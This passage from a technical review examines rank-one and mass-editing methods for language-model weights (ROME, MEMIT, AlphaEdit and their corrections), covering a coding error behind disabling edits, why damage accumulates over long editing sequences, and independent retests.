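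| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 88.69 | 140.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 16.52 | 4.57 |

For GPT-J, these averages imply an update roughly 500 times the normal size, close to the factor of 400 that Gupta and colleagues had measured in the weights before anyone knew the cause.

### Why the first word is different

The inconsistency affects every ROME edit, but k and kₒ differ enough to cause a collapse in only about 0.1% to 0.4% of cases. They can differ this much when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In that case, kₒ is the key of the first token in the text, which has no earlier tokens to draw on, while k is averaged over texts in which a prefix comes before the subject.

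Experiments by Yang and colleagues support this account. In GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens from normal CounterFact prompts fell in the same unusual region as the keys of the collapse cases. When the researchers put random text before the collapse prompts, those keys moved into the normal region. The difference therefore comes from the token's position, not from editing.

Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, whose software automatically places a special start marker before every text, so the user's first word is never the model's first token. None of the three collapsed on the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J until the researchers removed the marker, after which all three collapsed.

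The pattern also explains why zsRE produced no collapses. Its prompts are questions, which usually open with words such as "who" or "what", so the subject rarely comes first.

It is less clear why the first token's vector is so unusual. In the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can also draw on later ones, first tokens looked like any others, which suggests that the vector is unusual partly because the first token normally has no other tokens to draw on. Yang and colleagues also gave the first token the second token's position embedding, which encodes where a token stands in the text. This lowered the average perplexity after harmful edits from 19,878 to 1,398 in GPT-2 XL, but only from 28,835 to 26,978 in GPT-J, so position embeddings can explain only part of the effect.

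This explanation doesn't fit the edits that collapse Llama 2, because the start marker is in place and the subject usually has several tokens. The arithmetic is the same, with an average divisor of 0.01, but nobody has shown why a name ending in a full stop produces such different keys with and without a prefix. Yang and colleagues did not pursue the question because only 21 records are affected and none harmed the other four models they tested.

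### Consistent keys prevent the collapse but not every failure

The remedy is to use one kind of key throughout. Gupta and colleagues' r-ROME uses the averaged key, as the published formula requires, and their p-ROME uses the unprefixed key. C-ROME, from Yang and colleagues, also uses the averaged key. With C-ROME, the edits that had pushed perplexity above 10,000 left it within three points of the unedited model's value in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2.

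On these same facts, however, most of the edits now failed. The table shows C-ROME's results on each model's collapse cases, in percent:

| Model | Efficacy, bare prompt | Efficacy, prefix added | Paraphrases, prefix added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5.2 | 100.0 | 16.9 |
| GPT-J | 30.6 | 100.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 18.7 | 91.3 | 29.4 |

C-ROME installs the new value for the averaged key, but the test prompt begins with the subject and produces the unusual first-token key. The two keys barely overlap, so the edit has almost no effect on the prompt. This is an extreme form of the rewording problem, in which the edit fails even on the exact prompt used to make it. The same mismatch may also explain why MEMIT, whose published method also averages keys over prefixes, succeeded on so few hard edits in GPT-2 XL.

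Yang and colleagues' solution is to put one of the random prefixes from the editing step before such prompts when using the model. This restores efficacy and confirms the diagnosis. It is awkward in practice because someone would have to recognize the affected prompts and add meaningless text to them. Paraphrase scores also stayed below the 42% to 50% that C-ROME reached on normal cases.

p-ROME avoids the mismatch on the edited prompt, since it installs the value for exactly the key that the prompt produces. But for these subjects that is the key of a first token, which differs from the key the same word has anywhere else in a text. Consistent keys stop a bad edit from wrecking the model, while the choice between them decides in which contexts the edit works.

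### The corrected code over 5,000 edits

Gupta and colleagues tested all three versions on GPT-J with the same 5,000 CounterFact edits, first making each edit on a fresh copy of the model and then making them in sequence. They used CounterFact's original, lenient scoring.

| Version and mode | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ROME, single | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 |
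| r-ROME, single | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 |
| p-ROME, single | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 |
| Original ROME, sequential | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 |
| r-ROME, sequential | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 |
| p-ROME, sequential | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 |

When edits were made in sequence, the original code's scores approached chance level, whereas r-ROME retained nearly all 5,000 edits. The size of r-ROME's weight changes grew smoothly, without the sudden jump that a disabling edit produces, and GPT-J could still perform the four language tasks long after the original code had left it unable to.

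Gupta and colleagues report that r-ROME also improves generalization and locality for single edits, but their scores for the original ROME on GPT-J look doubtful. They list a paraphrase score of 96.29% and a locality score of 75.80%, while the ROME paper gives 99.1% and 78.9%, which leaves r-ROME almost no advantage. The lower scores nearly equal those the same study reports for the original code on GPT-2 XL (96.38% and 75.80%), so they may have ended up in the wrong row. On GPT-2 XL, r-ROME's paraphrase score was slightly lower than the original's and its locality score only 0.6 points higher.

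r-ROME also did not leave the rest of the model intact. Its locality after 5,000 edits was 21 points lower than after single edits. On the neighborhood prompts, the correct answer's average lead over the new one had shrunk to 0.16 percentage points, from 26.0 with single edits. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines at scale and that the updates keep growing. They regard this as an inherent limitation of ROME, which their correction doesn't remove.

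### An error still in circulation

In 2024, Akshat Gupta asked the maintainers of EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods, to adopt the corrected ROME code, and they agreed (*Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*). The library now offers the corrected version, R-ROME, but also keeps the original as an option.

Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, checked the explanation by making three new edits to GPT-2 XL with the library's original version. An edit that moved China to Antarctica, with "China" as the first token, multiplied perplexity by 50, and the divisor and the update's size were off by three orders of magnitude. R-ROME brought all the values for this edit back to normal. An edit that began with "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token, did no harm, and neither did one that made Paris the capital of Germany, where the subject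 came later in the sentence. The form of each prompt was enough to predict the outcome, though three edits are a small sample.

Other recent work evidently includes the old error by accident. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, single ROME edits made with EasyEdit raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, while MEMIT left it at 17.9 after 1,000 edits in one batch. One ROME edit raised perplexity to 21.8 million, so the average must exclude or discount the most extreme cases. On Llama 3.2, ROME raised perplexity only from 9.46 to 9.59. Anyone comparing ROME with a newer method on GPT-2 XL or GPT-J therefore has to check which version of ROME was used, because part of the newer method's advantage may come from the bug.

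### Which criticisms of ROME survive

The correction refutes the claim that disabling edits are a fundamental limitation of the method. ROME's sudden breakdowns in the sequential tests on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which made up the second of the two phases of forgetting, also came mostly from the coding error. The same error almost certainly affected the MEMIT paper's comparison, in which ROME's scores fell to about 50% after 10,000 edits, since a random sequence of that length would contain dozens of harmful edits. The correction also makes HardEdit much less useful as a general test.

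The coding error explains much less about Llama 2. Only 21 CounterFact records are harmful, so a random sequence of 100 edits has about a 9% chance of containing one. Li and colleagues found that ROME reduced Llama 2 7B to 0.1% on MMLU after 100 edits, whereas the 107 normal edits in the *Butterfly Effect* study barely changed the model's score on four MMLU subjects (36.9% to 36.8%). The two studies scored answers differently and may also have used different ROME settings, but a disabling edit among the 100 is unlikely to explain the gap.

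The correction does not fix the rewording failures. In the tests by Yan and colleagues with renamed subjects and by Xie and colleagues with misleading prefixes, R-ROME failed about as often as the original version, and the realistic question-answering tests used R-ROME from the start. The overlap formula would predict this, because the correction fixes the size of the update but does not bring the keys of different wordings closer together. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) similarly reports that, over 500 facts, the keys for a prompt and its rephrasing diverged more in deeper layers, and ROME's success on the rephrased prompts fell in parallel.

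The error also does not explain MEMIT's failures, because MEMIT's formula has no divisor of this kind. GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 MEMIT edits, and Llama 2 collapsed within 107 hard ones. The edits at which these sequences broke down were harmless on a fresh model, so the damage must have built up over many edits.

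## Why damage builds up across many edits

Researchers have traced the gradual damage from long editing sequences to overlapping keys, growth of the edited matrix, loss of its most important directions, and update rules that don't adequately account for earlier edits.

### Interference between overlapping keys

By the overlap formula, a ROME edit changes the output for every key that overlaps with its own. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended this formula to a sequence. After n edits, the output for an old fact's key k has changed by

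p(k₁, k) δ₁ + p(k₂, k) δ₂ + … + p(kₙ, k) δₙ

Here p(kᵢ, k) is the overlap between k and the key of edit i, and δᵢ is the change that edit i makes to the output for its own key. If the old fact is itself an edit, only later edits can damage it, so the earliest edits are the most exposed.

Suppose that 1,000 edits each make a change of length 1, and each overlaps with the old fact by 0.01. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, and their combined effect on the old fact is about √1,000 × 0.01 = 0.32, or a third of one edit's change. The old answer may stay intact. If all the changes point the same way, their combined effect is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 times one edit's change, and the old answer is unlikely to survive.

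Hu and colleagues link the overlaps to superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so editing one feature affects others. They computed the overlaps among 128 CounterFact subjects in every layer of 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. Every layer had nonzero overlaps. The average overlap was zero and most were close to zero, but a few were very large.

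These results do not fit well with their claim that interference accumulates linearly. Linear growth requires contributions that reinforce each other, but when overlaps average zero, negative values cancel positive ones. The few large overlaps may matter more. A single later edit with an overlap of 0.95 would change the old fact three times as much as the example's 1,000 edits with unrelated directions combined. This would fit the gradual forgetting that Gupta and colleagues observed, in which a model loses its earlier edits a few at a time.

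Hu and colleagues suggest that the model stores related facts together, but the paper's most striking examples of large overlaps are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In the first layer of GPT-J, the keys for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky had an overlap of 1.00, as did those for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. GPT-J's first feed-forward network runs in parallel with attention, so its keys depend only on the current token. The names in each pair probably end in the same token ("ovsky" and "1"), which would make their keys identical regardless of the facts stored about them. ROME edits GPT-J at layer 5, where the key also depends on the earlier words.

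Larger models seem to have less superposition. Hu and colleagues judge this mainly by kurtosis, which measures how sharply peaked and heavy-tailed the distribution of overlaps is. Kurtosis rose with size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. However, it doesn't measure how large the overlaps are, since multiplying them all by ten would leave it unchanged. Their plots do show overlaps closer to zero in larger models, but one would expect that from longer keys alone. Random keys typically overlap by about 0.018 in GPT-2 Small, where a key has 3,072 entries, and by about 0.008 in Llama 3 8B, where it has 14,336.

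The interference formula follows directly from ROME's update. A model can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions for facts as its keys have entries, so some interference is unavoidable once it stores more facts than that. But the main experiments measure overlaps in unedited models and do not follow a long editing sequence, so they don't show how much interference a model can tolerate.

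### Growth of the edited matrix

Interference also depends on the size of the changes δᵢ, which can increase over a sequence. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing Requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to two problems. Gradient descent optimizes each new value further than the edit requires, and the norm of the edited matrix keeps growing. The paper's method, ENCORE, stops optimizing each value early and penalizes large updates.

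Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, argue that the two problems reinforce each other. They measure the size of a matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When C is the identity matrix, an edit replaces W's output for the key k and leaves its response to perpendicular inputs alone. The squared norm therefore changes by

‖Wₙ‖² − ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² = (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

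where v_old is the output for k before the edit and v_new the output after it. In the toy model from the first section, W has a squared norm of 1.25. The edit there replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), which has the same length, so the norm stays the same. A new value of (0, 2) would instead raise the squared norm to 4.25.

The matrix thus grows whenever new values are longer than old ones. Old values lengthen as W grows because they are W's own outputs. The search for a new value starts from the old one, so new values lengthen too. In their measurements, the average squared lengths of both rose roughly in a straight line with ‖W‖², but the line for new values was steeper. If s_new and s_old are the slopes and K is the typical value of 1/‖k‖², which barely changed during editing, then

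‖Wₙ‖² ≈ R ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + constant, with R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old)

Because R is greater than 1, the squared norm grows exponentially. If each edit added 1%, for example, it would double about every 70 edits. The same argument works for a general C after a change of coordinates.

During MEMIT edits in Llama 3 and GPT-J, the logarithm of the norm did rise almost linearly, and editing success fell as it rose. However, the derivation uses measured values for the two slopes and does not explain why the slope for new values is steeper. It also describes ROME's update, while these edits used MEMIT.

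### Fixing the length of new values

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation with a small intervention called Norm-Anchor Scaling. They first make 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model to find the typical length of a new value, τ. During the sequence, they rescale every new value to this length without changing its direction:

v_new ← τ × v_new / ‖v_new‖

The length of new values then no longer grows with the matrix W, but the length of old values still does. If W becomes too large, the old values become longer than τ, and each edit shrinks W again. In the equation above, s_new becomes zero and R falls below 1, so the norm approaches a fixed level.

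The table shows how many CounterFact edits each method made before its overall score fell to 60 or below. PRUNE, like RECT, restricts the updates.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, original → anchored | GPT-J, original → anchored |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 3,200 |
| RECT | 400 → 1,400 | 2,800 → 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 → no collapse | 17,000 → no collapse |

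The sequence ended after 20,877 edits, so "no collapse" means none within that number. Fixing the length of the values delayed failure in every case, which is good evidence that growing values help cause it. MEMIT still collapsed in both models even though anchoring suppressed the explosive growth of the matrix, so something else, such as interference, probably also contributes.

The anchor probably does more than weaken each edit. On 1,000 single edits in Llama 3, MEMIT's efficacy was 98.2% with or without it, and adding it raised the paraphrase score from 80.3% to 82.1%. However, among the quarter of edits that the anchor shortened most, the paraphrase score fell by 2.8 points and efficacy by 0.8. The anchor's exact length matters little, since lengths between 4.64 and 5.95 gave almost the same overall score after 4,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

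Liu, Zhu and colleagues also varied the order of the edits, sorting 4,000 of them by the size of the change each would make to the unedited model. With the largest changes first, MEMIT scored 51.5 after 300 edits, compared with 85.9 in the usual order. With the anchor, the score was about 91 in both orders. Large early edits are especially harmful if growth compounds, but the two runs had also applied different facts by that point.

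The next table shows CounterFact scores after all 20,877 edits, made one at a time. Each cell lists efficacy, paraphrase score and locality in percent.

| Model | Unedited | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 / 9.4 / 89.8 | 66.3 / 58.8 / 50.0 | 98.0 / 82.7 / 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 / 15.3 / 86.2 | 84.6 / 58.4 / 69.0 | 90.4 / 55.1 / 73.2 |
| GPT-J | 15.1 / 17.6 / 83.7 | 62.7 / 54.6 / 54.7 | 98.7 / 90.7 / 60.8 |

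According to the paper, the anchored model was the only one compared that showed no clear degradation. But its locality in Llama 3 fell by 29 points from the unedited model, so it now favored the wrong answer on many neighboring facts. Most of its scores on the GLUE language tasks stayed stable throughout, though its ability to recognize paraphrases declined noticeably. On the zsRE sequence in Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit did about as well without the anchor.

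The main reported improvement, from 51.9% to 89.3% average success, also comes from a favorable comparison, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured it at the point where each original method had just collapsed.

### Damage to the dominant directions

The norm measures how large a matrix is but not which of its functions an edit disturbs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, therefore split the matrix into separate channels with singular value decomposition:

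W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each channel picks out the part of the input that points along vᵢ, multiplies it by the strength σᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. The vectors vᵢ and uᵢ are called singular directions and are unrelated to the value vectors of an edit. The input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. The dominant directions are those of the strongest channels.

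Zhang and colleagues tested where general abilities are located in Llama 3 8B by rebuilding feed-forward matrices from only their strongest channels. Channels holding 5% of the total strength recovered about 62.6% of the original performance on GLUE language tasks. Some of that performance could come from guessing, because these tasks have only a few possible answers.

In their next experiment, they divided the channels into ten groups with equal total strength and added random changes of the same Frobenius norm to the input directions of one group at a time. Changes to the strongest groups sharply reduced performance on general tasks, while changes to the weakest did little harm. A single measure of matrix size therefore cannot capture how much damage a change does, because the damage depends on which channels are changed.

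The test may exaggerate how fragile the dominant directions are. It takes fewer strong directions to make up a group's share of the total, so the same overall change alters each one more. The experiment still shows cause and effect, because the researchers chose which directions to disturb.

They then tracked the dominant directions through 2,000 MEMIT edits in Llama 3, made in 20 rounds of 100. Performance on the edits and on general tasks fell quickly after round 10 and had almost vanished by round 20. Over the same period, individual dominant directions rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals. A measure comparing the dominant parts of the edited and original matrices as a whole dropped sharply only after about round 15.

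This part of the evidence is only a correlation, and performance declined before the broader measure dropped, which counts against a causal reading. The rotation could also be a side effect of norm growth. For example, if the original matrix has one main channel of strength 3 and edits build up a new channel of strength 10 in perpendicular directions, the dominant directions appear to rotate by 90 degrees even though the original channel is intact.

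### Filtering out harmful changes

Zhang and colleagues turned their explanation into a repair called REVIVE, which can be added to existing editing methods. It expresses each update as a combination of the original matrix's singular directions:

ΔW = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

REVIVE sets αᵢⱼ to zero whenever uᵢ or vⱼ is dominant, then applies the rest of the update. A threshold on total strength determines how many directions count as dominant.

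Zhang and colleagues made 10,000 edits in Llama 3, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, in 100 rounds of 100. They report that REVIVE improved every method they combined it with. On zsRE in Llama 3, for example, MEMIT with REVIVE reached an efficacy of 83.45%, whereas plain MEMIT degraded rapidly. REVIVE moderately lowered locality when combined with another method, NSE.

These results support the spectral account, but the filter also makes updates smaller, which could also explain them. Removing an equally large part of each update from the weaker directions would show whether direction or size matters more. The number of updates also matters. Ten thousand edits in batches of 100 change the weights only 100 times, and Lin and colleagues found that larger batches did less damage.

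### How the update rule limits growth

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that MEMIT can edit 10,000 facts in one batch but fails when it edits them one by one. They therefore asked whether sequential edits could produce the same final weights as the batch.

Let Δₜ be the total change to the matrix after t edits, and rₜ the change in output that edit t would need in the original model. Their rule, written with equal weight on old and new facts, is

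Δₜ = Δₜ₋₁ + (rₜ − Δₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀAₜ⁻¹

The matrix Aₜ sums the products kkᵀ for the original keys and all edited keys up to t. Including the keys from earlier edits protects those edits in the same way as the original facts. The term Δₜ₋₁kₜ is the change that earlier edits have made to the output for the new key. Subtracting it leaves only the change that the new edit still needs to make. In exact arithmetic, this rule gives the same result after every edit as applying all the edits so far in one batch.

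Other rules leave out parts of this calculation. History-regularized rules, such as AlphaEdit in its usual form, keep the earlier keys in Aₜ but omit the subtraction. History-agnostic rules, such as plain MEMIT used one edit at a time, omit both the subtraction and the earlier keys.

For each kind, Liu, Liu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the norm's growth. The limits assume that no rₜ is longer than C_r and no key is longer than C_k. The constant α describes how well the keys cover all directions, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the original keys' covariance. The last column shows the simplest case, in which a single-entry matrix receives the same edit 1,000 times and all constants are set to 1.

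| Rule | Largest possible growth after t edits | Growth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | C_r t / (2√λ_min) | 500 |
| History-regularized | (C_r C_k / α)(1 + log t) | 6.5 |
| Batch-equivalent | C_r C_k / α | 1.0 |

The history-agnostic rule adds 1/2 every time. The history-regularized rule adds 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4, and so on, because Aₜ grows with each edit. The batch-equivalent rule accounts for earlier edits, which have already made most of the needed change. Repeating the same edit is a worst case. Real sequences seldom do this, and a method that checks the current output would change little after the first few repetitions.

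The proofs for the history-regularized and batch-equivalent rules also require the edited keys to cover every direction, which takes at least as many keys as dimensions. In Llama 3, 10,000 keys cannot cover 14,336 dimensions, so these two limits do not strictly apply to the experiments below. The limits describe what happens when a sequence becomes long enough.

### Ten thousand single edits

Liu, Liu and colleagues built all three kinds of rule into MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit. They then made 10,000 edits one at a time in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, editing several layers independently each time.

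The methods ranked as the theory predicted. History-agnostic versions typically degraded within a few hundred edits, history-regularized ones lasted for thousands, and batch-equivalent ones kept working to the end. The table tracks batch-equivalent MEMIT in Qwen3 on CounterFact. Its scores are percentages and count only the model's top prediction, so they are stricter than those in the original papers.

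| Edits | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Locality | MMLU | Norm of layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 |

General abilities hardly declined, but the norm of layer 4 grew by a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. In most of the other edited layers, the norm rose by only a few percent. The abstract's term for this growth, "time-invariant", therefore refers to the theoretical limit, not the experimental results.

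The low locality score is partly due to strict scoring. In Llama 3, the batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit scored 20.8% for locality after 10,000 edits, close to the 21.6% for GRACE, which does not change the model's weights. There is no comparable figure from an unedited model for Qwen3.

The researchers also tested partial weights for the two missing parts of the calculation, the earlier keys and the subtraction. Stability and performance improved as the weight on earlier keys increased. Because the edits and the model stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the update rule affects how long a model keeps working as edits accumulate.

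Even rounding errors can accumulate. A faster version of the method, which updates both Aₜ⁻¹ and the weights from their previous values, reached only 81.2% efficacy on Qwen3 after 10,000 edits. Recomputing the weights from the original matrix each time gave 91.3%, the same as the batch result.

The guarantee does not cover MEMIT's usual procedure, in which edits to one layer change the keys of the next. When Liu, Liu and colleagues applied their rule to this procedure in Qwen3, efficacy on CounterFact was 89.7% with values taken from the original model and 93.8% with values taken from the edited model, compared with 92.1% for a batch. Taking values from the original model is therefore not essential in practice, although the proof relies on it.

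They also tested four repairs, including PRUNE and RECT, that trim or redirect an update after an editing method has computed it. In theory, such a repair can slow growth but does not remove the underlying rule's limit. When they added the repairs to a history-agnostic version of AlphaEdit, the model collapsed only a few hundred edits later than it did without them. One of the four, SPHERE, is similar to REVIVE because it keeps updates away from a core part of the matrix. SPHERE's limited benefit when edits are made one at a time is a reason to test REVIVE with a batch size of one.

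### Linear and exponential growth

The linear limit for history-agnostic editing is compatible with the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues found, because the two results rest on different assumptions. The linear limit assumes that no edit needs a change in output longer than C_r, so each edit adds at most a fixed amount to the norm. In the account of exponential growth, the gap between new and old values widens as the matrix grows, so each edit adds a fixed percentage of the current norm.

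The equation for the squared norm covers both situations. If the squared lengths of new and old values differed by a constant amount, ‖W‖² would grow linearly with the number of edits and ‖W‖ only with the square root of that number, well within the linear limit. Growth becomes exponential when the difference increases with ‖W‖².

Liu, Liu and colleagues accept that C_r and C_k can grow with the weights, and use this to explain the explosive growth they saw shortly before collapse. This explanation is consistent with their theorem but makes the theorem less useful for predicting collapse. If the required changes grow in proportion to the norm, the history-regularized rule no longer guarantees logarithmic growth, and the upper limit on the norm becomes a power of t. In one run with history-regularized MEMIT, the norm rose dramatically at around 6,000 edits and performance fell sharply.

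In the step-by-step measurements by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, the norm oscillated strongly, especially in GPT-J, and sometimes fell substantially from one edit to the next. An exponential curve can thus describe the average trend in the sequences they fitted, but not the change from each edit.

### Which explanations compete?

Most of these accounts describe the same total change, Wₙ − W₀, at different levels. The effect on an old fact with key k is (Wₙ − W₀)k, which for ROME is exactly the sum in the interference formula. The length of this vector is at most ‖Wₙ − W₀‖ × ‖k‖, so limiting the size of the total change also limits the interference. The singular directions also show which parts of the matrix change. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured both the total change and its effect on the original keys, and both were smallest with the batch-equivalent rule.

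The accounts conflict over the main cause. Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason for failure in long sequences. But all three update rules started with the same model and facts, and therefore the same overlaps, and their results after thousands of edits were very different. Overlap makes interference possible, but the update rule largely determines how much interference accumulates.

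The evidence supports a role for both the size of changes, which the norm account emphasizes, and their direction, which the spectral account emphasizes. Fixing the length of new values delayed collapse, and random changes of equal size did very different amounts of harm depending on their direction. It is still unclear whether editing fails specifically because it damages the dominant directions. The evidence for this is the rotation during MEMIT edits, which norm growth might also cause, and the success of a filter that also reduces size.

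The main effect of superposition may be to limit how well any rule can do. When Qwen3 received 10,000 facts in a single batch, efficacy was also 91.3%, compared with 97.6% for the first 2,000. A batch has no order, so the order of editing cannot explain this loss. A likelier reason is that more facts share the same matrices, and their overlapping keys force the least-squares solution to compromise between them.

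## AlphaEdit: a repair for long sequences and its independent retests

If edits damage other facts because their keys overlap, one remedy is to change W only in directions that other facts do not use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added this restriction to MEMIT and became the best-known attempt to make long editing sequences safe. MEMIT balances the error on new facts against the error on old ones, a compromise that AlphaEdit is meant to make unnecessary.

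### Editing in the null space

Let K₀ hold the keys to be protected. Its null space (strictly, its left null space) is the set of directions perpendicular to all of them. A projection matrix P removes the part of a vector that lies along the protected keys and keeps the rest, so Pk₀ = 0 for every protected key k₀. If an editor multiplies its update Δ by P before adding it, then

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀ + Δ(Pk₀) = Wk₀

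and W returns the same output for k₀ as before, however large the update is.

Within this restriction, AlphaEdit minimizes the sum of the error on the new facts, the size of the update and the change in output for the keys of earlier edits, Kₚ. The solution is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K₁ and R are the new keys and the missing output, as in MEMIT. For the first edit in a sequence, this gives another key k′ the share (kᵀPk′) / (1 + kᵀPk) of the change. MEMIT's share is the same expression with C₀⁻¹ in place of P. MEMIT therefore weakens an edit's effect along directions that are common in ordinary text, while AlphaEdit removes it from those directions altogether.

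Suppose keys have three coordinates and the third is zero in every protected key. P then sets the first two coordinates to zero. The table shows the share of an edit with key (6, 0, 8) that other keys receive, first using the overlap formula with C as the identity matrix and then using the projection.

| Key | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|
| The edited key itself | 100% | 98% |
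| Protected fact, (10, 0, 0) | 60% | 0% |
| Paraphrase, (8, 0, 6) | 96% | 74% |
| Fact missing from the sample, (0, 9.95, 1) | 8% | 12% |

The protected fact no longer changes. The paraphrase loses part of the edit because its key lies partly in the protected directions. The unprotected fact receives slightly more of the edit than before, because the whole change must now use the one remaining direction.

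### Why the protection is only approximate

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Fang and colleagues estimated K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Llama 3's keys have 14,336 entries, and the keys from 100,000 facts almost certainly have at least a small component in every direction. The exact null space would then contain only the zero vector, and no edit would be possible.

AlphaEdit therefore also treats a direction as free if the protected keys hardly use it. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ measure this use, and the cut-off is 0.01. Because the protected keys still have small components along the free directions, the guarantee becomes a bound:

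‖ΔW K₀‖² ≤ 0.01 × ‖ΔW‖²

The same bound holds for the total change after many edits, so it loosens as that total grows. The effect of the cut-off also depends on the scale of the keys. If one model's keys are ten times as long as another's, its eigenvalues are a hundred times as large, so the same cut-off could leave it far fewer free directions.

AlphaEdit does not guarantee protection for facts outside the sample. When Fang and colleagues reduced the sample to a tenth of its size, locality on CounterFact in Llama 3 fell from 67.9% to 56.1%, while efficacy fell only from 98.9% to 95.2%. Locality was still rising between 90% and 100% of the full sample, so a larger sample might protect more. The kind of text should matter too, because a sample of encyclopedic facts protects arithmetic or program code only to the extent that these tasks use similar keys.

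AlphaEdit protects earlier edits less strongly than it protects the sample. It penalizes changes to those edits but does not prevent such changes, and all edits share the same limited set of free directions.

### The original results

The main experiment made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives efficacy, paraphrase score and locality on CounterFact, in percent.

| Model | Unedited | MEMIT | RECT | AlphaEdit |
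|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 66.1 / 63.6 / 61.4 | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 |
| GPT-J | 16.2 / 18.6 / 83.1 | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 98.8 / 86.6 / 72.2 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.2 / 24.3 / 78.5 | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 | 92.2 / 81.2 / 65.1 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 |

AlphaEdit did best in all three models, but its advantage varied by model. In GPT-J, MEMIT's edits worked almost as often, and AlphaEdit's advantage was mainly in locality. In Llama 3, the other locate-and-edit methods had largely failed, but AlphaEdit's locality was still 22 points below the unedited model's. The sample evidently did not protect the keys of similar subjects well.

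Llama 3 kept its original performance on six language tasks, including MMLU, through 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the other methods, its scores approached zero after 2,000 edits.

The AlphaEdit paper describes its 36.7% gain in the abstract as the average improvement from adding the projection to other methods, but in the introduction as the lead over the best competitor. It also reports a lead of 32.85 points in efficacy over RECT on Llama 3, although ordinary fine-tuning scored higher than RECT, at 83.3%. Fine-tuning did far more damage to locality and text quality, so AlphaEdit was clearly better overall.

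The projection may not explain the whole gain, because AlphaEdit also takes earlier keys into account and plain MEMIT does not. In a separate experiment that better isolates the projection, Fang and colleagues added only that step to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT. They report average improvements of 28% in editing and 43% in general abilities.

Some results in the appendix were weaker. Efficacy was only 70.8% on phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft. On questions that combine several facts, GPT-J scored 5.0% with AlphaEdit, or 9.1% when it reasoned step by step. For another test set, Fang and colleagues filtered out facts that produced unusually long internal vectors, because these edits could destabilize the model. The filter is sensible in practice, but it removes some of the cases most likely to cause damage.

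### What an independent reproduction confirmed

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the 2,000-edit experiments with the released code. Their efficacy, paraphrase and locality scores on CounterFact and zsRE were all within about two points of the published ones. They did not rerun the competing methods, so the reproduction confirms AlphaEdit's scores but not its lead over them.

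The reproduction's results for longer generated text did not match the original paper's. After editing, Llama 3 scored 3.4 for similarity to reference texts, compared with the published 32.4. Most of this gap existed before any editing, since the unedited model scored 3.6 in the reproduction and 24.1 in the original paper.

Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the repository's text-generation function mishandles prompts of different lengths in the same batch. With a standard function, the unedited model's scores moved closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherent text. They could not determine whether the code or the edits caused the incoherence. If the edits did, the standard scores did not reflect the damage because they only compare the probabilities of short answers.

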